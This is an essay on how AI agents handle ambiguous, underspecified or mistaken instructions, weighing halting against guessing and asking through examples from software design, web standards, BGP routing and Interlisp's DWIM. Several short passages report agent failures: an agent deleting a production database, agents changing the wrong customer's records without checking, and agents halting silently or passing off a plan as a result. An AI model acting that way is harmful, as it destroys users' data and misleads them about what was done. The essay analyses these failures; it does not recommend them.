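# How AI agents should handle unclear instructions: halting, guessing or asking

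## What makes an instruction unclear, and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is a language model that can act for a user by, for example, reading files, running commands, sending emails or booking flights, usually in many small steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model by itself only turns text into more text and needs other software to execute what it proposes. That software, called the harness, gives the model its tools, runs each command, returns the result and repeats the cycle until the work ends. It also passes the model's questions to the user, if it has a channel for them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding tools, are harnesses. Some engineers say "scaffold" instead, or use the two words for different layers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats them as the same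 thing and notes that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, which applies to every experiment in this area.

Users leave out information when they write to agents in ordinary language. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They selected conversations in which a researcher rephrased a query after seeing the answer, then compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits of time, place, population or field, 37% lacked precise technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the criteria or form of the answer. These figures show what kinds of information users omit, but not how often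 they do so, because the study covered only three people and the selection favours queries that had already gone badly.

### Five kinds of unclear instruction

A malformed instruction breaks the rules of its format, so the receiving program cannot read it as written. For example, a database server will reject `DROP DATABSE staging;` because the second word should be `DATABASE`.

An ambiguous instruction is well formed but has two or more plausible readings. In "delete the logs and backups older than 30 days", the age limit may apply to the backups alone or to the logs as well. A careful reader can write out both readings from the wording alone, without knowing anything about the server.

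An instruction is underspecified if, even with the available context, it leaves out something needed to determine the intended action, its object or its extent. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request. The user may want the agent to pay it, reject it or just report it; the agent in the example pays. She, Liang and Kang treat ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a gap between a query and the situation in which it is given. For example, "Restart the web server" is underspecified on a machine with four web servers but not on a machine with one.

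An instruction can lack important information and still look complete. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, context or constraints were unclear. A reader can see that something is wrong when a task that asked for a precise line count now asks for a suitable summary, or names the input file but not what to produce. But when they removed a rule about which data the agent may access, the remaining request looked complete.

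Researchers use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" differently, which matters when comparing their results. Huang and colleagues use "underspecification" for both. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, distinguishes them by their consequences: each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different but possibly complete answer, whereas an agent cannot complete an underspecified task until it obtains the missing information. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, call an instruction underspecified when it does not state the correct operation, object or scope, which is close to the definition above.

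An instruction contradicts itself when its demands cannot all be met. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a flight to Friday morning and, two lines later, to keep the original Saturday departure. Both requests are clear, so the user needs to drop one rather than add detail. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) warns that an agent may cancel a reservation before it notices that the rebooking instructions contradict each other, which leaves the user stranded.

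The last kind of unclear instruction rests on a false assumption. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, when the folder's record shows one item. An agent can catch that error with a single lookup, but others are harder to find. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes coding tasks in which the user describes a bug and suggests a plausible but wrong cause. Users often do this in real bug reports, and it frequently misleads agents. *XYBench* (2026) covers users who have picked the wrong method for their goal. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a database because the disk is full, when log files are what is filling it. Checking the facts in the request does not catch this mistake, because every statement in it may be true. The deletion will succeed, but the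 disk will soon be full again.

A parser, the component that checks a command against a grammar, rejects only malformed instructions. The parser in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, applies fixed rules about a command's structure and looks nothing up in the system catalogs, the server's record of what it holds. A correctly written command to delete a database therefore passes the parser even if the database doesn't exist or nobody wants it deleted. A later stage catches a name that matches nothing, but no stage checks whether the name is the one the user intended.

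A further difficulty with agents is that the user's English sentence never reaches a parser. The model interprets the sentence and writes a well-formed command, which is identical whether the interpretation was a wild guess or a confirmed choice. The agent has to raise any doubt before it writes the command.

### The old staging database

In an invented example, a user tells an agent to "delete the old staging database". A staging environment is a copy of a live system on which a team tests changes before release. The agent has full rights on a PostgreSQL server with three databases that fit the description. `staging_old` has "old" in its name, `staging_2023` is the one the team created first, and `staging_2024` is the one the team replaced last month. The command that deletes a database removes the directory containing its data, and PostgreSQL's manual page, *DROP DATABASE*, warns that it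 "cannot be undone". The harm from deleting the wrong database depends on what it holds and whether a backup exists. Ji and colleagues recount a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent, reportedly working on a staging task, deleted the production database.

The request is underspecified because neither its wording nor its context shows which database is meant. The kinds of unclarity also overlap here. "Old" is ambiguous, since it can mean the oldest, the previous one or the one somebody labelled old, and "the" presupposes that exactly one database fits. Zhao and colleagues base their whole analysis on the word "the". A request to cancel "the" reservation for a named passenger presupposes a single match, a presupposition that is false if the airline holds two.

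Before choosing or asking, the agent can look for more information. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes environments that an agent can inspect, such as a file system or a database, from services that it can reach only through a fixed interface. The staging server can be inspected. Suppose the logs show no connections to `staging_2023` for fourteen months, while configuration files show that nightly test jobs still use the other two databases. Most engineers would consider the matter settled and would be annoyed by a question. If all three databases have been idle since the spring, the same search would not settle it. Zhao and colleagues' rule is that the agent should look when a read-only lookup can decide the point, and ask the user when none can.

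When an agent looks for more information, it may also find problems that the instruction didn't hint at. Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that an agent should carry out and one that it should not. In 97 pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started using its tools. In one task, the user asks for a briefing on a document and describes it as the approved 2024 version. The file's own data agree, but the official registry lists 2025.

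An agent's interpretation of an instruction may be wrong even when the evidence seems to settle it. Logs and configuration files are evidence of how a database is used, but not of what the user intends. For example, the team may keep `staging_2023` untouched for an annual audit, and the user may have wanted `staging_2024` deleted because it costs the most to store. PostgreSQL refuses to delete a database while someone else is connected to it, unless the command forces the deletion, but a job that runs once a quarter will almost certainly be disconnected when the agent tries to delete the database.

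A lookup can also fail to return every record that fits the instruction. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple bound for this case. If everything an agent can read looks the same whether one record fits or two, it will act equally often in both situations, because its behaviour before its first question depends only on its instructions and what it reads. Telling it to be careful makes it act less often in both, including when only one record fits and acting is right.

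They then measured the harm in a retail benchmark whose customer search returns only the first match for a name and zip code. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code and ran 13 agents on 87 tasks. When the search returned the wrong customer first, the agents changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether they had the right account. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, did so in about one conversation in five. Requiring the user's street before the search returned any account made the error impossible, and task completion was the same as with a single customer.

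It is less clear how common such searches are outside benchmarks. In a sample of real lookup tools, about two in five of those that cap their results don't indicate that more records exist. But nearly all of them cap at ten or more, so they would list every match if a search fit two customers or three staging databases.

### The possible responses

Once it has looked, and if doubt remains, the agent has five options.

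| Response | What the agent does with the staging request | When the user can object |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Deletes nothing and ends the task, with or without a reason | No need: nothing has changed |
| Guess silently | Deletes `staging_2023` and reports that the job is done | Only after the deletion |
| State an assumption and proceed | Writes "I take this to mean `staging_2023`" and deletes it without waiting | In principle at once, in practice often too late |
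| Take a reversible first step | Renames `staging_2023` and announces a date for the deletion | Until that date |
| Ask | Lists the three databases and waits for an answer | Before anything changes |

An agent that states its assumption can end up deleting the same database as one that guesses silently, but its user knows about the assumption. How useful that knowledge is depends on when the user gets it. Zhao and colleagues accept disclosure as permission to act only if the user hears of the doubt while the agent can still undo the act. An agent that announces its assumption and runs an irreversible command a second later doesn't meet that standard, though the announcement does help the user know where to start looking for a backup. Renaming the database instead of deleting it gives the user time to respond. Any program that still depends on the database will fail to connect, somebody will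 probably complain, and the agent can restore the old name.

Asking takes several forms. Bao and colleagues gave their agents five explicit ways to communicate: request a missing detail, offer a choice between interpretations of the instruction, propose an alternative, ask for confirmation before a risky step, and report an obstacle. The first four invite an answer and keep the task open, while reporting an obstacle is closer to halting.

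Halting can produce two outcomes that look identical from the server's side. The agent may stop and explain that three databases fit the request, that it deleted none of them, and that it needs a name. It may also stop without a word, or finish with a plan that a hurried reader could mistake for a result. Either way, all three databases are intact and the agent has failed closed, meaning it took no action without evidence that the user wanted it. But the user needs the explanation to know what to add to the next request, and without it may go on believing that the database is gone. Liu and colleagues therefore pass an agent that explicitly declines or asks for clarification, and fail one that silently stops partway.

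How an agent stops when instructions are unclear depends partly on its harness. Ji and colleagues ran the same OpenAI model, Codex-5.1-mini, on unclear server-administration tasks in two harnesses. In OpenAI's own harness, the model asked a question in 31.8% of runs and ended with only an analysis, a plan or a dry run in 18.6%. In OpenCode, another coding harness, the figures were 10.5% and 25.7%. They suspect that OpenAI's harness offers the model an explicit tool for asking questions, which might explain the difference, but they did not test this explanation separately.

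People who design and study agents disagree about which response should be the default. Some favour failing closed, which means the agent takes no action until it can establish which action the user wants. Others favour a best-effort approach, in which the agent acts on the most plausible reading of the instruction. A third group thinks the agent should ask the user what they meant and act only on the answer.

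## The case for halting: fail-closed rules in software and security

Suppose the agent with three staging databases cannot tell which one its user wants deleted. If it does nothing, the user loses a few minutes and the company pays for some disk space a little longer. If it deletes the wrong database and no backup exists, the data is gone. The argument for failing closed rests partly on this difference in harm. People also usually notice a refusal and fix its cause, whereas a permission granted by mistake may go unnoticed for months. An agent that cannot establish what its user wants should therefore take no action.

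### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, turned this argument into a design principle for controlling who may read or change the information in a shared computer. Under the principle, which they called "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

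An administrator who wants only payroll staff to open a folder of salary records can list either the people who may open it or the people who may not. Either list will eventually contain a mistake. If the administrator leaves a payroll clerk off the list of people allowed in, the clerk cannot work and complains the same morning. But a salesperson missing from the list of people kept out can read everyone's pay, and probably nobody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder add that in a large system somebody will overlook some of the files entirely. Those files get the default setting, which should therefore be no access.

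They recognised that refusing access can also do harm. They counted keeping a legitimate user out of a system as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and changes, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

Access rules alone would not protect the staging databases, because the agent's full rights on the server allow it to delete all three. To apply the principle here, the agent has to treat its reading of the instruction as something that needs permission. It deletes a database only once it has evidence that the user meant that one.

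### Fail-fast design

Engineers who build computers that must keep running arrived at a similar rule. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, describes the practice at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant systems. Each module was "fail-fast". It checked its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and at the first error it signalled a failure and stopped instead of passing a bad value on.

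Gray distinguishes reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing on time. A module that stops at every doubt can be very reliable and still of no use to anyone. How much a halt costs depends on how long the repair takes:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that fails every two weeks and needs 90 minutes to restart is available about 99.6% of the time, which Gray considered unacceptable for hospitals and steel mills. Tandem kept a spare copy of each process, which took over within milliseconds when the first one stopped. Over seven months, customers with more than 2,000 systems reported 166 failures, or one per system every 7.8 years. Gray believed that customers reported only half of their failures, so he estimated the true interval at about 3.8 years, compared with a week or two for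 conventional systems. These figures show that a system can stop its parts readily and still keep running, but they cover Tandem's whole design, including the spares, so they can't show how much fail-fast modules contributed.

The spare was useful because most software faults disappeared on a second try. In the logs of several dozen systems, Gray found 132 software faults, and the retry failed in only one of them. But a second agent that reads "delete the old staging database" will find the same three databases, so the agent has to wait for the user to clarify. By Gray's formula, an agent that works for an hour between halts and gets each answer within a minute is available 98% of the time. If each answer takes an hour because the user is in a meeting, the agent is available 50% of the time.

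*Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) makes the case for halting in ordinary business software. In its example, a program reads the maximum number of connections from a configuration file, but a developer has mistyped the setting's name. One version of the program falls back on a default of ten, much as an agent might guess without telling the user. Nothing seems wrong until customers run into mysterious slowdowns, which may take days to trace. Another version stops at once with a message giving the name of the missing setting and the file, and the developer fixes the typo in 30 seconds. The times are illustrative, but most programmers will recognise the story.

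Much of the benefit in that example comes from the error message. Shore wants a message to contain what a person needs to fix the problem, which "result was null" does not. A reader pointed out that a user who had left out several settings would hit one failure after another. Shore agreed, in *Fail Fast and User Interaction* (2005), that when users edit the file themselves, the program should check all of it and report every problem together. An agent that halts over the staging database should likewise read the rest of the request before it reports back.

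Pat Helland's *Fail Fast Is Failing… Fast!* says that failing fast has been the dominant approach to fault tolerance for more than 40 years, but that cloud computing has made it harder to apply.

### XML, XHTML and HTML5

A strict rule protects nobody if users move to a system without it. The standard example is the attempt to make web pages strict.

HTML, the language of web pages, uses tags to mark headings, links and so on. The browsers of the 1990s displayed faulty pages as well as they could, in the spirit of Postel's law, the advice to be liberal in what one accepts. According to Leanpub's *Introduction* to HTML parsing, most pages contained errors and relied on whatever repairs the browsers happened to make.

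In 1997 a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, was designing XML, a stricter language for documents and data. W3C's archived wiki page *DraconianErrorHandling* records a split in the group. The "Draconians", among them Tim Bray, wanted every breach of XML's basic syntax to be fatal, and Bray called the browsers' approach a "race-to-the-bottom". The "Tolerants" wanted something closer to what browsers already did. The Draconians won the vote 7–4. James Clark, the group's technical lead, was on the losing side. He thought users and developers should choose what to do with invalid data, and announced that he would keep giving them that choice even if the standard forbade it.

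The rule that came out of the vote is a little milder than its reputation. *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (Bray, Paoli and colleagues, 2008) defines a fatal error as one that the software must detect and report. The software may then look for further errors, and may hand over the raw text to help someone correct them, but it must not go on processing the document as normal.

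XHTML, a version of HTML rewritten as XML, applied this rule to web pages. Gregor (2009) describes how a small bug in a script could misplace one quotation mark and make the whole page unusable, where a forgiving parser would have mangled an element or two. Gregor accepted strictness in source code because programmers can catch syntax errors before release. But scripts assemble many web pages on demand, so an error may first appear to a reader, who did not cause it and cannot fix it.

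Most authors stayed with ordinary HTML. In 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and director of the W3C, conceded that the switch to XML had not worked. ITWriting's *Reinventing HTML* quotes his explanation that authors had not moved "largely because the browsers didn't complain". His explanation fits the view that a strict rule has little effect while a forgiving alternative is available. It fits less well with the idea that strictness drove authors away, since authors who never saw an error had not experienced that strictness.

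There were other explanations too. *Why Tim Berners-Lee is Wrong* points out that XHTML added no significant new functions, so authors had little to gain by switching. Baron (2009) blames the failure of its successor, XHTML2, on a working group that had become hostile to browser makers. The episode therefore doesn't show how much strictness mattered. I would give more weight to a later concession by Bray, who had argued for the strict rule. In a comment on van Kesteren's *Inherently Instable*, he accepted that the web might never have taken off if it had required well-formed pages early on, and said that strictness belongs in messages between machines.

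Berners-Lee proposed a new HTML working group as the remedy, and W3C's *Reinventing HTML* (2006) opened the plan for discussion. HTML5, the version that followed, specifies how to repair every error. Under WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the current standard, if a tag contains the same attribute twice, the parser keeps the first and ignores the second. If the file ends in the middle of a tag, the parser drops the tag. A browser may stop at an error instead, but according to Leanpub's *The HTML parser*, none does. Programs that check pages for their authors must still report errors, so authors can learn about mistakes even though browsers display the page.

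The developer Robin Berjon argues in Smothered in Hats' *The Death of Draco* that different programs handled the same XML file in the same way because the standard fixed the result for every input. XML's supporters had credited its strictness instead. HTML5 achieves the same consistency without stopping at errors, so a designer can make error handling predictable without making it harsh. Olav Junker Kjær, another commenter on van Kesteren's post, ranked specified recovery first, stopping second, and the undefined handling of early HTML last.

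A predictable repair can still be the wrong one. An author who wrote an attribute twice may have meant the second. On a web page, the usual result is a picture in the wrong place, and nothing is lost. The first premise of the case for halting is that a wrong action does far more harm than a missing one. That is true for deleting databases but mostly false for displaying web pages, which is why HTML5 can carry on after an error.

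### When stopping does damage

Failing closed also differs from failing safely. A system fails closed when it takes no action, and fails safely when it ends in a state that does no serious harm. When the power goes out, an electric lock can stay locked or release. A vault should stay locked, but a fire door must release because there may be people behind it. For the files that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, failing closed is usually safe too, since a file that nobody opens stays as it was.

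Halting in the middle of a task may not be the safest choice. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. After 40,000 it reaches some accounts marked "dormant" and cannot tell whether the user wants them moved. If it halts, some customers will exist only in the new database and the rest only in the old one, and any program that uses only one of them will miss some customers. Finishing the job, with or without the dormant accounts, might do less harm.

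Gray describes the same problem in processes that stop partway and leave a database "in a mess". His solution is the transaction, a group of changes the system applies completely or not at all. If the agent makes its changes inside a transaction, halting cancels them and both databases return to their original state. This works only for changes the system can reverse, and an agent that has already emailed 40,000 customers about their new accounts cannot take the emails back.

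Stopping causes little disruption before the first change, so the agent should search the records for odd cases before it moves any of them. If it still gets stuck, it should reverse or complete the current step before it stops.

A program can also stop only the task that failed. Shore gives the example of a program that works through a queue of commands. When one command fails, the program alerts an administrator and goes on to the next. It shuts down only if the fault is in the part that loads the queue.

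### How Internet routing confined the halt

Internet routing shows what happens when engineers apply this idea to a very large system. The Internet consists of many separate networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. Two neighbouring routers keep a session open and use it to send updates, which list routes and their attributes.

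The first BGP specification, from 1989, required a router that detected an error to notify its neighbour and close the session. APNIC's *Notes from NANOG 89* (2023) reports the same rule in the 2006 version. Closing a session affects every route the routers have exchanged over it, even if only one was faulty.

Chen, Scudder and colleagues explain in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (2015) why the damage spread. Routers forward some unrecognised attributes without checking them, so a malformed attribute can cross several networks before it reaches a router that recognises it. That router then closes its session with a neighbour that only forwarded the message. By then, copies may have reached many such routers, which also close sessions. When a session reopens, the neighbour sends the same update and the session closes again. APNIC notes that the cycle continues until the faulty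 route disappears, and that an attacker could use it to cut networks off.

Under the 2015 revision, RFC 7606, a router in most cases responds to a malformed update by removing only the routes in that update, as if its neighbour had withdrawn them. It keeps the session and all other routes. This still fails closed, because the router doesn't guess what the faulty attribute meant. Ignoring the update would be riskier, because the router might keep using an old route that the update was meant to replace. A router may discard the attribute and use the rest of the update only if the attribute doesn't affect which routes it chooses.

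Withdrawal can leave some destinations unreachable, and if routers inside one network end up with different routes, traffic may loop between them. Chen and colleagues expect such loops to be rare and consider them less of a problem than closed sessions. Withdrawal also requires the router to read the list of routes in the update. If it can't, it cannot identify which routes to withdraw and has to close the session or ignore a whole class of addresses. *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025), a draft proposal, would put a simpler copy of the list at the start of the update so that a router could still find the affected routes when the main list is damaged.

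*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), a critique of software that tolerates faulty input, reports that many routers were withdrawing routes before the standard allowed it. Other routers were slow to adopt the practice. In 2023, eight years after the standard was revised to allow it, a small Brazilian network announced a route with an attribute that was not yet part of the standard. Most routers passed it along, but routers made by Juniper recognised the attribute, treated it as an error and closed their sessions.

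Something similar happened on 20 May 2025. APNIC's *Is ‘Postel’s law’ causing protocol ‘ossification’?* (2025) reports that this time Juniper's routers forwarded a malformed update and routers from another maker, Arista, reset their sessions. Ben Cartwright-Cox's *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (2025) describes unstable routing and, at worst, a brief loss of connectivity for some networks. In the NANOG discussion *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (2025), one network operator wrote that Juniper's error-tolerance setting kept sessions up, but warned that networks further along might still be affected.

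That warning points to a weakness of small halts that Herrin (2023) had raised two years earlier in *JunOS/FRR/Nokia et al BGP critical issue*. Herrin defended closing the session because it forces an operator to step in. If distant routers merely "did their best" with a damaged route, its owner would struggle to find out why traffic was failing. This is the second premise again, since people notice a large halt sooner than a small one. Chen and colleagues do require routers to log the entire malformed update, but the log belongs to the operator who received the update, who may be several networks away from the one who caused the fault.

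### Applying the rules to plain language

All of these rules rely on a specification. An XML parser can detect an unclosed tag, and a router can detect an attribute of the wrong length. An agent told to "delete the old staging database" has no specification that would classify the instruction as faulty, so it has to notice the problem itself, using the same model that may already have misread the request. If the agent considers only one reading, a rule to halt when in doubt has no effect.

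Fail-safe defaults partly help with this. An agent that halts only when it spots ambiguity will act on any request whose ambiguity it misses, just as a list of people barred from the salary folder lets in anyone left off it. An agent that deletes `staging_2023` only if it has evidence that the user meant `staging_2023` works like a list of people allowed in. It is more likely to stop at a request that looks complete but isn't, such as the one from which Huang and colleagues removed the rule about data access.

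But evidence of what a user wants is never complete. A parser can verify that an XML document is correct, but nearly every request in English leaves something unsaid, so an agent that insisted on proof would hardly ever act. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and deleting a database should require more than renaming a file.

The agent's command does follow a specification, so the harness can apply a fixed rule to it. For example, it could detect `DROP DATABASE` and compare the name in the command with the user's words. The user never typed `staging_2023`, so the harness would block the deletion until the user did. This crude rule would block many correct deletions and let through a wrong name that the user had typed by mistake. But users could predict what the rule would block, whereas Ji and colleagues found that an agent's habit of asking can change with the harness.

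The second premise also depends partly on the designer. The payroll clerk notices a refusal because the folder won't open. An agent has to report its refusal, and if it is running overnight, even a clear message will go unread until morning.

Confining the halt to the affected steps is easier to apply to agents. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the old staging database, renew the server's security certificate, and point the nightly tests at the newest remaining database. Renewing the certificate doesn't depend on which database the user wants to delete, so the agent can go ahead with it. The change to the tests may depend on that, so the agent should leave them alone until it knows. A BGP update lists the routes that the router must withdraw, but a user's request doesn't list which steps depend on which, so the agent has to work that out. If it can't, it should hold back the whole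 request.

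## The case for interpreting and carrying on

The engineers who designed the early Internet also expected unclear input, but they wanted programs to make the best of it. Engineers now call this advice Postel's law, after the computer scientist Jon Postel. It entered the Internet's numbered series of technical documents in RFC 760, *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (1980), which specifies how computers on different networks exchange small packets of data. Postel had tried to make the specification explicit, but different people would write the software at each end, so he allowed for "the possibility of differing interpretations". He therefore said each program should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it receives.

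Postel had used the same words a few months earlier in the RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol Specification* (1979). In the 1981 revision, *RFC791 (ip)*, he changed "should be conservative" to "must be conservative". His request to accept data covered only datagrams that programs could interpret, such as one with a technical error "where the meaning is still clear".

That example describes a malformed message with one plausible meaning, such as `DROP DATABSE staging;`, whereas "Delete the old staging database" is well formed but unclear. Read literally, Postel's law doesn't require an agent to pick one of the three databases. But his reason for the law applies to agents more strongly than the law itself. If people who set out to write a complete specification still expected readers to disagree about it, a user who types one sentence to an agent will leave far more open to interpretation.

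### Why an agent should usually carry on

An agent that halted at every gap in its instructions would never start work. Suppose a user asks an agent at 11 p.m. for a report on last quarter's sales, then goes to bed. The company's financial year starts in February, so "last quarter" could mean the last calendar quarter or the last financial one. The user also didn't specify the currency, the length of the report, the file format or whether to subtract returned goods.

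Most of these gaps are easy to fill. The agent can use the currency of the company's accounts and copy the layout of the previous report. Only the quarter is really in doubt, and if the agent chooses the wrong one, the user can see that in the morning, ask for the other and have it ten minutes later. If the agent halts at 11:05, the user wakes up without a report. Asking a question would have the same result, because nobody is awake to answer it.

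Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models fill such gaps correctly in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 requirements that a developer might have, 20 for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its job, and the researchers checked whether the model's answers also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather.

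The 41.1% figure is less of a problem for a view that relies on filling obvious gaps than it may seem, because 98% is a strict standard and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Later models probably do better, since the reasoning model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed more requirements than the smaller Llama model. The weak result for conditional requirements is more worrying, because many harmful gaps are missing exceptions. A user who writes "delete the old staging database" may not think to add "unless the auditors still need it".

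Longer instructions only partly solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into a prompt, the models followed each one less reliably, and accuracy fell by as much as 19%. Without being told, the models already met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts. A method that chose which requirements to state gave better results with prompts that were 43% shorter. It is therefore better to leave some requirements out, provided that somebody has checked what the model does without them.

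### Do What I Mean

Programmers built a system on this view more than fifty years ago. In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalls starting to program in 1960 and being appalled when the computer reported that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70. He thought that if the computer could identify the word he meant, it should have accepted it and continued, since people's time was worth more than a computer's. Years later, while working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters, he realised that any competent programmer looking over his shoulder could have worked out what he meant to type, even without knowing what the program was for.

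Teitelman's solution was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which became part of Interlisp, a Lisp programming system. He dates it to 1970, although an Interlisp manual gives 1968 in *Background and Acknowledgements*. The Daily Omnivore's *Do What I Mean* (2012) quotes a later statement of the principle by Teitelman and his colleague Larry Masinter, that a system "should make reasonable interpretations when given unrecognized input".

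The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* explains how the system corrects mistakes such as `ITIMS` where the programmer meant `ITIMES`, the function that multiplies whole numbers.

1. The system finds no function called `ITIMS`. Instead of stopping with an error, it calls DWIM.
2. DWIM picks a list of words that suits the context. For an unknown function, it uses common functions and ones the programmer has used recently. For an unknown variable, it first tries the variables of the function in which the error occurred.
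3. It scores each word on the list by its closeness to the unknown one, where closeness = 1 − (number of disagreements ÷ length of the longer word). `ITIMS` lacks one of the six letters in `ITIMES`, so the score is 83%. The usual minimum is 70%.
4. If one word scores higher than all the others and reaches the minimum, DWIM chooses it. If two words tie, it chooses neither. For example, `CONZ` is equally close to `CONS` and `COND`, so DWIM leaves it alone and the program stops as usual.
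5. DWIM prints the correction, repairs the program so that the error won't recur, and continues the computation.

Even a system designed to guess would not choose between equally good candidates. By the same rule, an agent asked to delete a database should not delete any if it finds three equally plausible matches.

Programmers could choose how much DWIM corrected without their approval. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections immediately and reported them. In CAUTIOUS mode, the default, it proposed each correction and waited for approval. Some corrections to stored programs required approval in either mode, such as replacing a 9 with an opening parenthesis, which shared its key on many keyboards. Teitelman explains that a missing parenthesis changes the structure of the whole expression, so this was a bigger change than fixing a misspelled name.

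Even in CAUTIOUS mode, DWIM took the default answer if the programmer didn't reply within a set number of seconds. For spelling corrections, the default was initially yes. DWIM allowed three times as long for questions about parentheses, and programmers could stop the timer to think by pressing the space bar. Teitelman describes users who started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made.

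A question with a time limit suits an agent that works overnight, because it lets the user object if they are present and delays the work only briefly if they are away. But if the default answer is yes when time runs out, the agent will treat a sleeping user as having agreed.

### When a wrong guess does no harm

According to the manual, DWIM "almost never" made a wrong correction, but this was the judgement of people who had built the system, and they gave no counts. The manual argues more convincingly that "no harm is done" when DWIM is wrong. The program had already hit an error, so without DWIM it would have stopped and the programmer would have had to step in. After a wrong correction, the programmer interrupts the computation, reverses the change with the UNDO command and makes the repair that the program needed anyway.

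The argument is sound if the programmer notices the correction and can reverse it, and if the program would otherwise have stopped. Interlisp helped programmers notice and reverse corrections. DWIM printed a message for nearly every correction. By his own account, Teitelman introduced UNDO in the same year as DWIM, together with a history that recorded the corrections. Users could reverse a single early operation and keep their later work, which helps when they discover a mistake late.

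The introductory primer for Interlisp gives an example of a wrong correction. If DWIM doesn't recognise a function called `MY-FUNCTION`, it may take the hyphen for a minus sign, try to subtract `FUNCTION` from `MY`, and rewrite the program to match. A programmer who missed the message wouldn't know that DWIM had introduced an error.

The manual gives one exception to its claim. A wrong correction might start a destructive computation and lose information before the user could interrupt it, though the manual says this had not yet happened.

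The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, tells a story about DWIM guessing wrong. The story is folklore, with no date and an unnamed victim. Teitelman had supposedly added DWIM to the program that handled typed commands at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California. The text editor there put a `$` at the end of backup files' names, so a colleague typed `delete *$` to remove all the backups, but there were none. DWIM reported that it had found no match and was assuming `delete *`, then began deleting every file. The colleague stopped it after about half a dozen.

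Even if this never happened, the story shows a flaw in the method. The two commands differ by one character in nine, so the manual's formula would rate them 89% similar if DWIM applied it to the whole line. The formula estimates whether the user made a typo, but it doesn't factor in what the corrected command will do. DWIM announced its interpretation but started deleting immediately, so the announcement saved only the files it hadn't reached. Stopping would have done the colleague no harm, because there were no backups to delete.

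The agent with the staging databases is in a similar position, because it loses little by waiting and cannot reverse a deletion. If it chooses wrongly, no error message will alert the user.

The Jargon File adds that Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typing errors, and that it often miscorrected other people's. Some of those people said the name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine". An agent could make the same kind of mistake if it learned from one team that "old" means "the one we just replaced" and then took instructions from another team.

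### How tolerance lets errors spread

Guessing may do harm even when every guess is right. Daly (2023), in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, quotes a Lisp textbook that mentions DWIM and calls this kind of leniency dangerous because it hides errors that programmers would otherwise detect easily. Thomson and Schinazi develop the same objection for Internet protocols. They agree that programs must survive defects and attacks, but they reject silently tolerating unexpected messages, including by working out what the sender probably meant and carrying on.

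Suppose one program sends slightly faulty messages, and the programs that receive them accept them anyway. The sending program's developer never hears of the fault, and other developers make the same mistake. Eventually the fault becomes part of the protocol in practice, whatever the specification requires, because a new program that rejected the faulty messages couldn't communicate with much of the network.

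Developers of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had to accommodate a fault of this kind. A program opens a TLS connection with a message that can carry optional fields in any order. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last field was empty. Those servers were wrong, but there were too many to ignore, so developers of other programs had to make sure their messages never ended with an empty field.

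Thomson and Schinazi think a protocol tends to settle at one of two extremes. When most programs reject faulty messages, a new program that sends them fails at once, so its developer fixes it. When most programs accept them, new programs can send them without failing and must accept them too. A single strict program in a permissive network mainly hurts its own users. The web settled at the permissive extreme, and browsers handled faulty pages consistently only once HTML5 specified how to repair each error.

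### Whether users stop specifying

This objection applies only partly to agents. A browser has to display pages written for other browsers, but a user's request usually has to work with only one agent, so other agents don't have to accept that user's vague phrasing. However, users switch agents, and companies update the models their agents run on. A user may depend on a particular guess without knowing it until a new model guesses differently.

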